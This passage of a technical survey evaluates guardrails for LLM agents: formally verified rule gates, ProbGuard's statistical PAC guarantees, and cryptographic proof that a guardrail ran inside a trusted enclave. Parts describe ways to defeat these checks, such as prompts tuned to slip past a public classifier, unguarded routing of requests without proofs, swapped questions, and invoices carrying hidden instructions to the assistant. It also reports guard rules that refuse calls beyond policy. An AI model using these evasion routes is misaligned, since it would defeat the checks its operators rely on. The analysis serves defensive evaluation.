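The main objection to all these systems is that the proof starts after the most error-prone step, translating the rules into a formal language. Dantas and colleagues cite a high error rate for translations into a planning language, but that rate does not directly apply to Soteria and LeanGuard, whose developers reviewed the rules by hand. Experiments with the guards themselves provide mostly indirect evidence about translation errors.

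He and colleagues had a language model draft Soteria's rules from the written policies, then compared the rules with the policies clause by clause. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced 24 to 41 formulas for each. While auditing the results, they still found that some rules were encoded wrongly and others were missing. They corrected these errors but do not report how many there were. A careful review by people who knew the system well had therefore missed errors in a few dozen rules, and neither Dafny nor the gate could have found them. A company would have to find such errors in production, where nobody audits every run.

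Kamath and colleagues answer the objection with an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the Agent-C rules for the retail tasks. With these rules, an agent based on a small model, Qwen3-8B, achieved 100% compliance and 42.11% task success, the same as with the handwritten rules. The researchers conclude that language models can make formal guarantees accessible to people who don't know the rule language. But the generated rules differed from the handwritten ones and tended to contain extra checks. The equal scores show only that these differences did not affect the results for one model on one set of tasks. For example, a missing rule against paying for an order twice would not change the scores if no task gave the agent a reason to pay twice.

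LeanGuard's results allow a rough estimate of how often overly strict rules block calls. Sankar and colleagues identify two rules in their Lean policies that go beyond the written policy, one of which limits how often the agent may modify an order. The guard stopped 1,702 calls, 164 of them only because of these two rules, so about one in ten refusals had no basis in the written policy. These refusals may also explain part of the drop in retail task success from 73.9% to 66.0%.

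The second estimate concerns rules that are missing or too weak. A language model compared the agents' actions with the written policy and flagged 9.7% of runs without the guard. With the guard and its explanations of refusals, it still flagged 6.5%, even though no call had broken the Lean policy. Sankar and colleagues audited these 88 runs. Some were flagged because of requirements missing from the Lean policy, and some because the simulated confirmation screen had recorded consent wrongly. In others, the evaluating model was wrong. For example, it flagged roaming in 18 cases although the customer's line was abroad. Because the 6.5% includes the evaluator's errors as well as the policy's, the true rate of missed violations is probably lower. Sankar and colleagues accept the objection in principle and describe their guarantee as relative to the reviewed specification.

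VIGIL's results are the most useful here because Li and colleagues compared its verdicts with labels on 152 agent runs. VIGIL found 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. Unlike the perfect scores above, these figures can reflect mistakes in any part of the system. The solver applies the formal rules consistently, so most of the errors probably arise earlier, when VIGIL turns tool calls into events and written specifications into rules. A guard with a provably correct evaluator could have the same error rate given the same events and rules.

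Sometimes the written policy is itself defective, and even a perfect translation would preserve the defect. Li and colleagues also ran VIGIL on 216 executions of published skills and confirmed violations in 34 of them. One of these revealed a defect in how the specifications of several NVIDIA skills fit together, and the maintainer acknowledged it.

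## What does PAC-correctness guarantee?

Soteria proves a plan correct before the agent acts. *Pro2Guard* (Wang and Sun, 2025), from the AgentSpec team, describes a guard that uses statistics instead. The guard learns from recorded runs how an agent usually behaves. During each new run, it estimates the probability that the agent will stay safe and intervenes when this falls below a threshold. Wang and Sun claim that the estimate is probably approximately correct (PAC-correct), meaning it lies within a stated distance of the true probability with a stated confidence.

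The guard was called Pro2Guard in the August 2025 preprint. Wang and Sun renamed it ProbGuard and reversed the threshold in a revised version prepared for the software engineering conference ASE 2026. Pro2Guard intervened when the probability of a violation rose above its threshold, so a Pro2Guard threshold of 0.1 corresponds to a ProbGuard threshold of 0.9. The figures below follow the revised version.

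### From recorded runs to a probability

Wang and Sun illustrate the method with an agent that does household tasks. The agent must never stay out of the kitchen for time T or longer while the stove is on. Turning on the stove and going to another room are each harmless, but together they can start a fire.

ProbGuard reduces everything it observes to the predicates in the rule. This rule has three: the stove is on, the agent is in the kitchen, and the time T has passed. Each is either true or false, which gives eight combinations, and each possible combination is a state. A developer also has to specify which states can directly follow which others.

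ProbGuard then learns a discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC) from recorded runs. A DTMC is a model in which the current state alone determines the probability of each next state. Suppose there are 30 runs. Each starts with the agent in the kitchen and the stove on, and ends when the agent turns off the stove or the hazard occurs. The counts in this table are invented for illustration.

| From | To | Times observed | Observed frequency | Smoothed probability |
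|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the kitchen, stove on | Stove off | 26 | 26/34 | 27/36 = 0.75 |
| In the kitchen, stove on | Away, stove on | 8 | 8/34 | 9/36 = 0.25 |
| Away, stove on | In the kitchen, stove on | 4 | 4/8 | 5/10 = 0.50 |
| Away, stove on | Hazard | 4 | 4/8 | 5/10 = 0.50 |

The last column uses Laplace smoothing, which adds one imaginary observation to every possible transition:

P̂(j | i) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ),

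where nᵢⱼ is the number of observed moves from state i to state j, nᵢ is the number of observed moves from i to any state, and kᵢ is the number of states that can follow i. Without smoothing, a transition that happened never to occur in the recorded runs would have a probability of zero, and the guard would treat it as impossible.

A model checker, a program that calculates properties of such models, can now find the probability of staying safe. Let x be this probability for an agent in the kitchen with the stove on, and y for an agent that has left. Then

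x = 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × y and y = 0.50 × x + 0.50 × 0,

because turning off the stove ends the run safely and the hazard ends it unsafely. The solution is x ≈ 0.86 and y ≈ 0.43.

In Wang and Sun's own illustration of the stove rule, the probability for an agent that plans to leave the kitchen is also 0.86, and the threshold is 0.9. Because the probability is below the threshold, ProbGuard adds a warning to the agent's prompt with the rule, the current state and the reason for the prediction. The agent can then turn off the stove before it leaves. In the invented example, with a threshold of 0.7, the warning would come only after the agent had left.

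Since the chain stays fixed after training, ProbGuard can calculate each state's probability in advance. The calculation takes about 430 milliseconds, whereas looking up a stored result takes 13 milliseconds in a model with eight states. The guard is in effect a table with one probability per state, and the threshold determines which states trigger a warning. Raising the threshold has no effect until it passes another state's probability.

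The method can also handle deadlines. In the driving experiments, Wang and Sun attach a countdown to the chain. It starts when, for example, the traffic light turns green, and stops when the car moves. If the countdown runs out, the model enters a permanent violation state, so the requirement that the car move in time becomes a requirement that the model never reach this state. As printed, the countdown mistakenly accepts a response one step after the deadline, and no amount of training data would reveal this error.

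The countdown would also suit Rule 2, the 60-second deadline for a manager's approval, which no gate can enforce. Before a transfer, ProbGuard could estimate how likely the approval is to arrive in time, and the company could postpone the transfer if that probability is low.

### How many observations does the bound require?

Let P be the true probability that the agent stays safe and P̂ the probability in the learned chain. The chain is PAC-correct for an error ε and a confidence parameter δ if

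Pr(|P̂ − P| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

The outer probability, Pr, is over the random choice of training runs. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of possible sets of training runs would produce an estimate within 0.1 of the true value.

Wang and Sun take the required number of observations from Bazille, Genest and colleagues (2020), in *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains*, a peer-reviewed paper. For each state i, the number of visits nᵢ must satisfy

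nᵢ ≥ (1.1B)² × (2/ε²) × ln(2/δ′) × [1/4 − (m − 2ε/3)²],

where δ′ is δ divided by the number of states. This division keeps the total chance of a bad estimate in any state below δ. The quantity m is the largest distance between ½ and the observed frequency of a transition out of the state. B, the conditioning number, measures how strongly small errors in single transitions can affect the final probability.

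Take a model with eight states, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and a state from which the agent moves to each of two others half the time:

1. 2/ε² = 200.
2. δ′ = 0.05/8 = 0.00625, so ln(2/δ′) = ln 320 ≈ 5.77.
3. m = 0, so the bracket is 0.25 − 0.0667² ≈ 0.2456.
4. The product is about 283 visits to this state, before the factor for B.

The factor for B can be very large. Bazille and colleagues explain why with a chain that rarely leaves its starting state. Suppose that at each step it moves to a safe state with probability 0.001, to an unsafe state with probability 0.001, and otherwise stays put. It eventually ends up safe with probability 0.5. If the learned model has 0.0015 and 0.0005 instead, each transition probability is off by only 0.0005, but the model ends up safe with probability 0.75. This error of 0.25 is 500 times larger, because the chain keeps taking steps until it leaves, so where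 it ends up depends only on the ratio of the two small probabilities.

| Conditioning number B | Factor (1.1B)² | Required visits to the state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.21 | About 343 |
| 481 | About 280,000 | About 79 million |

These two values of B are the lowest and highest that Wang and Sun report for their household models, which they say need between 530 and 100,000 runs. The lower figure is plausible because a run may not pass through every state, so it could take 530 runs to collect 343 visits to each.

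The upper figure does not fit the formula. The agent would have to visit the state about 790 times per run to reach 79 million visits in 100,000 runs, but household tasks are short series of steps such as picking up an object and opening a door. A less even split would lower the requirement to about 20 million visits at best, and the number of states has little effect because it enters only through a logarithm. Without the square, the factor 1.1B would give about 150,000 visits, which is close to the reported maximum. The square may therefore be missing from Wang and Sun's calculation, although nothing in the paper confirms this.

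ProbGuard's use of the theorem departs from it in two further ways. In the appendix, Wang and Sun divide the permitted error by B but also keep the factor (1.1B)², so they correct for B twice. For B = 481, this raises the requirement to about 19 trillion visits. The extra visits would not weaken the guarantee, but the algorithm's stopping rule in the main text does not require them.

The other mismatch is that ProbGuard's smoothing always adds one observation to each transition. Bazille and colleagues instead calculate the amount for each state so that smoothing adds at most a tenth to the statistical error, which explains the 1.1 in the formula. Suppose B = 1, ε = 0.1, and we observe 87 moves from a state, about the minimum the formula requires in the eight-state model. If all 87 lead to the same one of two possible next states, their method would add about 0.2 observations to each transition.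 The difference stops mattering with more data, but it means that the theorem does not directly cover ProbGuard's smoothing on small samples.

In the stove example, B is 2 because an agent that has left the kitchen has a 50% chance of reaching one of the two outcomes in the next step. With four states, the formula requires about 1,200 visits to the state where the agent is away. The 30 runs contained eight such visits, so the developer would need roughly 4,500 runs to certify even this small model.

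### An estimate of 0.95 may mean 0.85

Suppose a developer collects enough runs for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and ProbGuard estimates a probability of 0.95 that the agent will stay safe. If the threshold is 0.9, ProbGuard does not intervene. But the guarantee would still hold if the true probability were 0.85. The agent would then break the rule in 15% of such cases, three times as often as estimated.

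The developer has to raise the threshold by the permitted error, to 1.0, to make sure the guard intervenes whenever the true probability is below 0.9. Smoothing gives every possible transition a positive probability, so the estimate is below 1 in every state from which the hazard is reachable, and the guard would intervene in all of them. With ε = 0.01, a threshold of 0.91 would be enough, but the eight-state example would then need about 28,800 visits per state instead of 283, again before the factor for B.

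The 95% confidence is the probability that the collected training runs produce an accurate estimate, not the share of runs that are safe or of the guard's decisions that are correct. The developer collects the training runs once, so if they happen to be unrepresentative, the same wrong estimate applies to every later run. Even an accurate estimate doesn't mean the agent is safe. If the agent breaks the rule in 70% of runs and the model's estimate is 68%, the model satisfies the definition even though the agent is dangerous.

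A PAC guarantee therefore covers an estimated number in a model of the agent, whereas the theorems for Agent-C and LeanGuard cover a gate's decisions. A gate doesn't need this estimate to enforce Rule 1. The estimate is useful when a gate has nothing to refuse, as with Rule 2, or when it would refuse too late for the agent to finish its task another way.

### What the model leaves out

The bound compares the learned chain with a true chain over the same states. It assumes such a chain exists, which means the agent's future depends only on its current state. This is a strong assumption for an LLM agent, because the model reads the whole conversation before each action, while the state contains only a few predicates.

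Rule 2 shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose that in half of all runs a manager is at her desk and approves the transfer after five seconds, and in the other half she is away and never does. On average, every two runs contain one approval and 65 seconds of waiting, so the chain learns an approval probability of 1/65 per second. After 20 seconds without an approval, the manager is certainly away, and the true probability of an approval is zero. But the chain does not record this, so with 40 seconds left it gives a probability of 1 − (64/65)⁴⁰, or about 46%. More runs would only tighten the guard's estimate around this figure. The developer would need to add a predicate such as "more than five seconds have passed" or "the manager is at her desk".

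Merging different tasks into one state can hide a risk in the same way. Suppose half of the household tasks involve only cooking, and the agent stays safe in 99% of them. The other half send it to another room, and it stays safe in 73% of those. Until it leaves the kitchen, the agent is in the same state in both kinds of task. The estimated probability of staying safe from that state is 0.86, which is right on average but wrong for each kind. With a threshold of 0.8, the guard gives no early warning in the second kind, even though the agent's actual chance of staying safe there is below the threshold.

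ProbGuard makes such omissions likely because it takes its predicates from the safety rule. This keeps the model small and saves the developer from choosing predicates. But a rule usually describes the harm, not its early signs. The stove rule does not mention the user's instructions, and Rule 1 does not mention whether an invoice contains a hidden instruction to the assistant.

Wang and Sun name the Markov assumption as a primary threat to the validity of their results and write that an incomplete or coarse abstraction can bias the learned probabilities. They also state that the PAC guarantee does not cover an inadequate abstraction, and they propose better methods for finding predicates as future work. The paper has no test of whether a set of predicates is adequate, so a developer would have to check the estimates against new runs, for example by counting how often the agent stayed safe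 in cases with an estimate near 0.8.

The bound also requires the developer to know which transitions are possible. ProbGuard specifies them in a short piece of hand-written code and assigns a probability of zero to any transition the code excludes, however often it happens in practice.

Finally, the guarantee does not account for attackers. It requires the training runs to come from the same distribution of tasks and surroundings as later runs. By default, ProbGuard draws the inputs uniformly, while an attacker chooses them deliberately. If the payments assistant handled 10,000 ordinary invoices during training, the chain may correctly show that the assistant almost never requests an unapproved transfer. A forged invoice written to provoke such a request changes the probabilities, but the guard keeps using the old ones. The same happens without an attacker when the company switches to another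 language model, because ProbGuard collects its runs before deployment and does not update the chain afterwards.

### Thirty runs in a driving simulator

Wang and Sun tested ProbGuard in two settings with 30 training runs per driving scenario or household task, which they acknowledge is far fewer than certification requires. For the simplest case, a single proportion counted from the start of a run, the standard formula ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) gives 185 runs for an error of 0.1. With 30 runs, it guarantees only an error of about 0.25, much larger than the 0.04 difference between an estimate of 0.86 and a threshold of 0.9.

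They answer that certification and practical use are separate questions. The bound determines how many runs a certificate needs, and the experiments test whether the guard is useful with a realistic amount of data. That is a reasonable way to test a tool, but none of the tested models had a PAC guarantee at the error and confidence that Wang and Sun analyse, so the results can support ProbGuard only as a heuristic.

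The driving tests used Apollo, a system that combines neural networks with hand-written control logic and does not contain an LLM. Wang and Sun included it to show that the method works for any system whose states a program can observe. The scenarios came from a tool that generates traffic violations. Wang and Sun measured how long before a violation ProbGuard's estimate first fell below the threshold, and they also ran ProbGuard on safe drives to count false alarms.

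| Scenario | Warning at threshold 0.3 | At 0.5 | At 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stopping at a yellow light | 15.84 s | 15.84 s | 15.84 s |
| 2. Emergency stop at a red light | 13.41 s | 13.41 s | 13.41 s |
| 3. Collision | 0.34 s | 1.76 s | 23.87 s |
| 4. Emergency stop at a red light | 0.01 s | 0.01 s | 15.15 s |
| 5. Emergency stop at a red light | 6.22 s | 9.33 s | 21.06 s |
| 6. Collision | 12.57 s | 23.02 s | 38.66 s |
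| 7. Yielding in a traffic jam | 0.77 s | 0.77 s | 0.77 s |
| False alarms on safe drives | 0% | 75% | 100% |

The abstract of the 2025 version reports that ProbGuard predicted 100% of violations and collisions and gave up to 38.66 seconds of warning. The 38.66 seconds come from the strictest threshold, at which ProbGuard also flagged every safe drive. A guard that flags every drive would also predict 100% of violations, so that figure alone doesn't show that ProbGuard can distinguish unsafe drives from safe ones.

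The threshold of 0.3 is more informative, because ProbGuard raised no false alarms there and still warned before the violation in all seven scenarios. The earliest warning came 15.84 seconds ahead, but those in scenarios 3, 4 and 7 came less than a second ahead. One check takes about 0.1 seconds, so in scenario 4 the car would have had no time to react. Wang and Sun also compared ProbGuard with REDriver, an earlier guard for self-driving cars, which warned of the collision in scenario 3 between 0.38 and 0.77 seconds ahead, depending on its settings. ProbGuard therefore warns earlier than REDriver in that scenario only at thresholds that produce many false alarms.

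The paper describes its estimates as well calibrated and gives the example of a slow-moving car in scenario 3, whose estimated collision risk rises from 47.15% to 56.78% when another road user has priority. An increase makes sense, but with 30 runs the uncertainty is larger than the difference between the two estimates.

More data would hardly help certify the driving models with the formula above. The car stays in the same abstract state from one control cycle to the next more than 99.9% of the time, so B lies between 10⁷ and 10⁸. Even with B = 10⁷ and the most favourable split, an eight-state model needs almost 10¹⁶ visits to each state. At Apollo's ten control cycles per second, collecting them would take more than 25 million years of driving.

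For driving, Wang and Sun therefore replace smoothing with plain observed frequencies and use a different theorem by Bazille and colleagues, which needs only 185 to 1,016 runs. The stove example shows why so few are enough. Without smoothing, the equations for x and y give x = 26/30, the share of the 30 runs that ended safely. Bazille and colleagues prove that this match between the learned probability and the observed share always holds for the probability of a failure between two visits to the starting state. The learned chain is then as accurate as counting failures, which does not require the factor for B.

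But the theorem covers only that one probability. ProbGuard compares its threshold with the probability from the car's current state, which few runs may have reached. In the stove example, 185 runs would contain about 50 visits to the state where the agent is away, too few to give the same assurance about the estimate from that state. This estimate matters most, because the guard uses it to decide whether to intervene after the agent has left the kitchen.

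Plain frequencies also bring back the problem of unseen transitions. If a car collides in 5% of runs, 30 training runs have a 21% chance of containing no collision. The model would then assign every state a collision risk of zero, so ProbGuard would never warn of a collision.

### Household tasks with a language model

The second setting is closer to the agents discussed so far. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, controlled an agent in SafeAgentBench, a simulated home with hazardous tasks. When the estimate fell below the threshold, ProbGuard either stopped the agent or added a warning to the prompt and let it continue. The last column is calculated from the other two. It gives the unsafe share of all runs that ended in either an unsafe outcome or a completed task.

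| Guard | Threshold | Unsafe | Completed | Unsafe share of these runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% | 41% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 20% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 20% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 34% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 37% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 23% |

In its strictest setting, ProbGuard reduced unsafe outcomes from 40.63% to 2.60%, but task completion fell from 59.38% to 10.42%. According to the 2025 abstract, the agent with warnings maintained "up to 80.4% task completion", which could easily give readers a better impression of the warnings than the table supports. With warnings, the agent completed 47.74% of its tasks, and 80.4% is that rate divided by the 59.38% it completed without a guard.

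A guard that stopped runs at random would still prevent some harm, but it would reduce unsafe outcomes and completed tasks in the same proportion, so the share in the last column would stay at 41%. ProbGuard lowers this share, so its estimates contain some information about which runs are dangerous. At thresholds of 0.5 and 0.3, though, the share falls only to 34% and 37%, and random stops would also have produced most of the reduction in unsafe outcomes. At 0.9, ProbGuard halves the share but also stops most of the harmless runs. This comparison assumes that each run without a guard was either unsafe or completed, which the first row suggests, since its two percentages add up to 100%.

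With warnings, the agent failed to complete 0.4 tasks for each unsafe outcome that the guard prevented, compared with 1.3 tasks when the guard stopped the agent at the same threshold. But the agent still caused an unsafe outcome in about one run in seven when it was warned. A warning is text in a prompt and, like A2AS's codified policies, works only if the model follows it. For an irreversible action such as a bank transfer, the company would still need a gate.

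The tests were also easier than real use. ProbGuard learned a chain for each task from 30 runs of that task, but a deployed agent receives tasks with no recorded runs. The model ran at a temperature of 0, which removes most of the randomness from its choice of words, so the 30 runs of one task may have been nearly identical. If so, they provided much less information than 30 independent runs would.

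The PAC bound could not have predicted the results with warnings, even with unlimited training data, because the recorded runs show how the agent behaves when nobody interrupts it. An intervention changes what the agent does next. ProbGuard does not estimate the separate probability that an agent turns off the stove after a warning.

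## What does cryptographic proof that a guardrail ran prove?

The guarantees described so far help only if the guard is switched on. A company that runs its own payments assistant can check this. But suppose a company rents the assistant from a vendor, who promises that a gate checks every large transfer for a manager's approval. The assistant runs on the vendor's servers and the vendor keeps its prompts secret, so the company has to take the vendor's word.

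*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the vendor prove cryptographically that the guard, or "guardrail", ran. The adversary it considers is a developer who advertises a public guardrail but skips it, misconfigures it or runs an altered version. Sahara AI's project page for the paper describes a fictional investment adviser whose developer advertises fact-checked answers but has disabled the fact checker and told the model to recommend the developer's own shares.

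### From loading the guard to checking the proof

The method uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area in which code runs shielded from the machine's operator. Through remote attestation, the TEE platform signs a statement of which code it loaded. A proof takes five steps:

1. The developer puts the guard and its configuration into a wrapper program f, whose source code is public, and loads f into an isolated environment called an enclave. The TEE computes a measurement m, which is a hash of the program.
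2. The developer gives f the private agent as a secret input. This happens after the measurement, so m doesn't depend on the agent.
3. A user sends an input x. The program f runs the agent, applies the guard to its inputs, tool calls and outputs, and produces a response r.
4. The program computes d = Hash(x, r) and requests an attestation document that contains m and d. The platform signs the document with a key that the developer cannot reach.
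5. The user checks that the signature leads back to the platform's published certificate, that m matches the hash of the public program, and that d matches the hash of the question and response.

The signature check detects a forged document, the check of m detects an altered guard, and the check of d detects a swapped response. If all three succeed and the hardware is sound, f produced r from x. The checks don't show whether f applies the guard properly, so the user or someone the user trusts has to read f's source code to find out.

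Jin and colleagues built a prototype with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run tools and chat on platforms such as Telegram. They ran it in Nitro Enclaves, the TEE offered by Amazon Web Services (AWS). A proxy inside the enclave is the agent's only route to a language model, so all the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls pass through the guard. The two guards they tested were Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which extracts factual claims from a response and checks them with a web search.

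### Tampering, delay and cost

Jin and colleagues simulated tampering by changing a line of the guard's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation document in 100, and the response shown to the user in another 100. The user's checks caught every change. Any working hash function and signature scheme should produce this result, so it mainly shows that the software has no obvious bugs. None of the trials tested whether a harmful response could get past an unmodified guard.

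The enclave slowed the agent down:

| Task | Without TEE | With TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 29.7% |
| Response to a chat message | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 27.8% |
| Response to a factual question | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 24.8% |

Jin and colleagues attribute the delay to encryption and to network proxies inside the enclave. They report an average increase of 34%, but the four figures in the table average 30%. Creating an attestation document took another 98 milliseconds, and checking one took 5 milliseconds.

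An AWS server large enough for the enclave cost $0.192 per hour, or about $138 for 30 days. That is 18.5 times the price of a small ordinary server that could run OpenClaw, which would cost about $7.50 for the same period. The difference might matter to a hobbyist, but it would not matter to a company that transfers $40,000 at a time.

### Valid proofs of harmful responses

In the same experiments, Llama Guard 3 missed 46% of the unsafe content (recall 0.54), and 41% of its alarms were false (precision 0.59). Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56. Loki did better and found 81% of the non-factual responses, but it also flagged 39% of the factual ones.

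A user can therefore receive a harmful response along with a valid proof that the guardrail ran. Jin and colleagues write that the proof "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety".

The miss rate could be much higher when the developer is dishonest. The guard has to be public so that users can verify its measurement, which means the developer can study it too. A developer could try prompts for the private agent until its misleading answers get past the guard, and every answer would still come with a valid proof. Jin and colleagues recommend that users accept proofs only for guards that the community considers best practice. This would exclude obviously weak guards, but the developer could still test the agent against a good public classifier.

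The proof is more useful when the check is exact. A gate for Rule 1 only looks up whether an unused approval exists, so reading its code doesn't help the vendor get an unapproved transfer past it unless the code has a bug or the rule has a gap.

### What does the measurement cover?

In Nitro Enclaves, the measurement consists of several hashes. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* lists one for the whole enclave image, one for the Linux kernel and boot files, and one for the applications. Sahara AI tells users to compare the application hash. By AWS's description, that hash would stay the same if a developer changed only the kernel, which controls everything the guard receives. A careful user would therefore also compare the hash of the whole image.

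The user also needs a correct value to compare against. Sahara AI suggests computing it from the released enclave image or rebuilding the image from the source code. Only rebuilding shows that the image contains the published code. A user who checks the signature but not the hashes learns nothing about the code, because an enclave in debug mode also gets a signed document, with zeros in place of the hashes.

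Even the full measurement leaves out much of what determined the prototype's responses:

| Component | Covered by the measurement? |
|---|---|
| Code that calls the guard and acts on its verdict | Yes |
| Operating system and software libraries | Yes |
| Llama Guard 3, the classifier itself | No, an outside service ran it |
| GPT-5.1, the agent's language model | No, an outside service ran it |
| Web pages that Loki consulted | No |
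| The developer's private agent | No, it was a secret input |

The third row matters most. The enclave sent each text to OpenRouter, a service that provides access to many models, and acted on the returned verdict. The attestation establishes that the code made this call. If the service had used a smaller model or different weights, the measurement would have been the same and every check would still have succeeded.

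The developer could also try to fake the verdict, because the enclave's network traffic passes through the server that hosts it. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) advises developers to assume that an attacker controls that server's kernel. Jin and colleagues note that f can use an encrypted connection and accept only the service's known certificate. The user then knows which service answered, but still not which weights it used. Jin and colleagues leave the user to decide whether to trust the service.

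If the classifier ran inside the enclave, the measurement would cover its weights. Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion parameters, which take up 16 GB at two bytes each. Nitro keeps the whole guard in memory, which is already the main reason for the higher price, so adding the classifier would raise the price further.

For Rule 1, the gate needs no classifier. The attestation covers the code that reads the approval records, but not whether the records are true.

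The private agent is another weak point. In the prototype, a small server inside the enclave accepts a text and returns an attestation document for it. If the agent can run arbitrary commands there, it might request a document for a text that the guard never checked. In *ClawGuard*, the announcement of the prototype, Jin therefore assumes that nobody can run such commands inside the enclave. The paper suggests limiting the private part to prompts, with no executable code. That restriction would be a problem for developers who want to keep their own code secret.

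### Responses without a proof

In the design, f creates a new attestation document for every input. In the OpenClaw prototype, the agent requests one only when the user asks for it or when the model considers a question important enough. A proof for one response does not show that the guardrail ran for the others. Because the developer usually runs the chat account, it could forward only requests for proof to the enclave and send all other messages to an unguarded agent on an ordinary server, and every proof that users checked would still be valid.

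Users can prevent this by asking for a proof every time and ignoring any response without one. This adds about a tenth of a second per document, which is short enough to be practical. But it doesn't protect the company's bank account if the vendor keeps the bank credentials outside the enclave, because an unguarded program can then transfer money without sending the company any response to check.

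The company could instead make the credentials unusable without the guard. AWS's key management service can restrict a decryption key to enclaves with a particular measurement. If the company controls this key and encrypts the credentials with it, only the attested program can decrypt them. Mediation is then complete for transfers that use those credentials, as long as the program never passes them to the agent.

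The prototype also leaves the user's input out of the hash, so d = Hash(r). If the company asks whether a manager has approved order 17, a dishonest vendor could ask the agent about order 12 instead, receive "Yes", and pass this answer on with a valid proof.

A nonce, a fresh number that the user supplies and the platform signs, would not expose the swap. AWS's *Get the NitroTPM Attestation Document*, which describes a related product, recommends nonces to guard against the reuse of old attestation documents. Here the document is new, and the vendor could send the user's nonce along with the wrong question. To expose the swap, the hash has to include the question, as it does in the paper's main design.

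Keeping proofs for a later audit raises a smaller problem. According to AWS, an enclave's certificate expires three hours after issue, and AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* tells users to check that the current date is within the certificate's validity period. An auditor who followed these instructions a year later would reject every proof. The auditor would have to check the certificate against the time stated in the attestation document instead.

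### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof can cover the classifier's weights without a TEE. The operator of a model first publishes a commitment c, a short value that fixes the weights W without revealing them. For an input x and output y, the operator then proves the statement

"I know weights W such that c is the commitment to W and the model with weights W turns x into y."

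The verifier learns that the statement is true but nothing more about W. An operator that switched to a cheaper model could produce a valid proof only with negligible probability. This guarantee holds even if the operator owns the machine, but it depends on cryptographic assumptions and a correct implementation.

*NanoZK* (2026) splits this proof by layer. The operator runs the model, publishes a hash of the values between each pair of adjacent layers, and proves each layer separately. The hashes link the layer proofs, so many machines can work on them at once. NanoZK also keeps the input secret, so a proof about a guard would need an extra step to show that the input was the message in question.

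The main obstacle is cost. *DiFR* (2025) and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) report times for earlier systems, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) gives more recent ones:

| System | Model | Time to create the proof | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose compiler (2025) | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 2,646 s per token | DiFR |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion | 803 s per pass through the model | DiFR |
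| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 7 billion | 388 s | Towards Verifiable AI |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | 13 billion | 131 s for 512 tokens | zkLLMPoT |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | Just over 1 billion | 41–59 s for 512 tokens | zkLLMPoT |

These figures are not directly comparable, because zkLLMPoT is designed to prove how a model was trained and its times cover only some of the model's operations. Still, they suggest that proofs are getting faster.

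DiFR cites an estimate of 18 days to prove an answer of 2,000 tokens with zkLLM. The estimate assumes a separate proof for each token. An operator who already has the finished answer could in principle prove one pass over the whole text, which should be much faster.

A judge's output takes far less computation to prove than a chatbot's because it is only a verdict. If one forward pass is enough, the proof would take around six and a half minutes, judging by zkLLM's proving time for a model about the size of Llama Guard 3. That is roughly 700 times as long as the check itself, which took about half a second in the enclave. Few people would wait that long for a chat message, but a company might before it sends a large file of personal data to a new recipient.

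Proofs that take less computation also check less. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI* commits to all the values in a computation but opens only those along a path through the network, so a single check could miss an error elsewhere. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes 12.4, but the proof grows from 183 kB to about 3.4 MB.

Even the full proof shows only that the committed classifier returned "safe" for a message, not that the agent's software obeyed the verdict or sent that same message. The proof also doesn't change how much unsafe content the classifier misses.

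### Who authorised the transfer?

Neither kind of proof shows whether the assistant had permission to make a payment. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose signed receipts for this purpose. Their system, AgentBound, assesses each proposed action under three sets of rules and applies the strictest verdict. For a $40,000 transfer, the result might look like this:

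| Source of the rules | Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated authorisation | The assistant may transfer up to $50,000 | Permit |
| The owner's "constitution" | A manager reviews transfers above $10,000 | Review |
| The bank's action contract | The bank accepts transfers from this agent | Permit |
| Combined | | Review |

The receipt records the action, the three verdicts and the outcome. It also identifies the delegation, the version and hash of the constitution, and the version of the bank's contract. The agent signs first, then AgentBound signs the whole record, including the agent's signature. As with Wang's certificates for single actions, an auditor can later replay the decision. If the company raised the limit in May, the receipt shows which limit applied to a transfer in April.

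Kaul and colleagues write that this lets others verify governance independently. But they assume that the signing keys and the decision engine are uncompromised, that the engine decides before the action, and that the receipts go into a log that nobody can secretly alter. A dishonest operator with the keys could make the transfer first, work out the correct verdict afterwards and sign a receipt that passes every check. The operator could also issue no receipt, which the company would notice only by comparing the log with its bank statements.

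The preprint's example receipt also has a gap that matters for Rule 1, because it records that the action requires human approval but has no field for who approved it or when. Kaul and colleagues report no experiments yet. They define a benchmark and leave its results to a future release.

### Attacks on the hardware

Remote attestation depends on a signing key that the machine's operator cannot obtain or misuse. In 2025 and 2026, researchers broke such protections on several Intel and AMD server processors. SGX and TDX are Intel's trusted execution environment (TEE) technologies, and SEV-SNP is AMD's.

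| Attack | Disclosed | What the attacker needs | Affected technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, Battering RAM | 2025 | Physical access | TEEs on servers with DDR4 memory, including SGX |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Physical access and control of the operating system | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with newer DDR5 memory |
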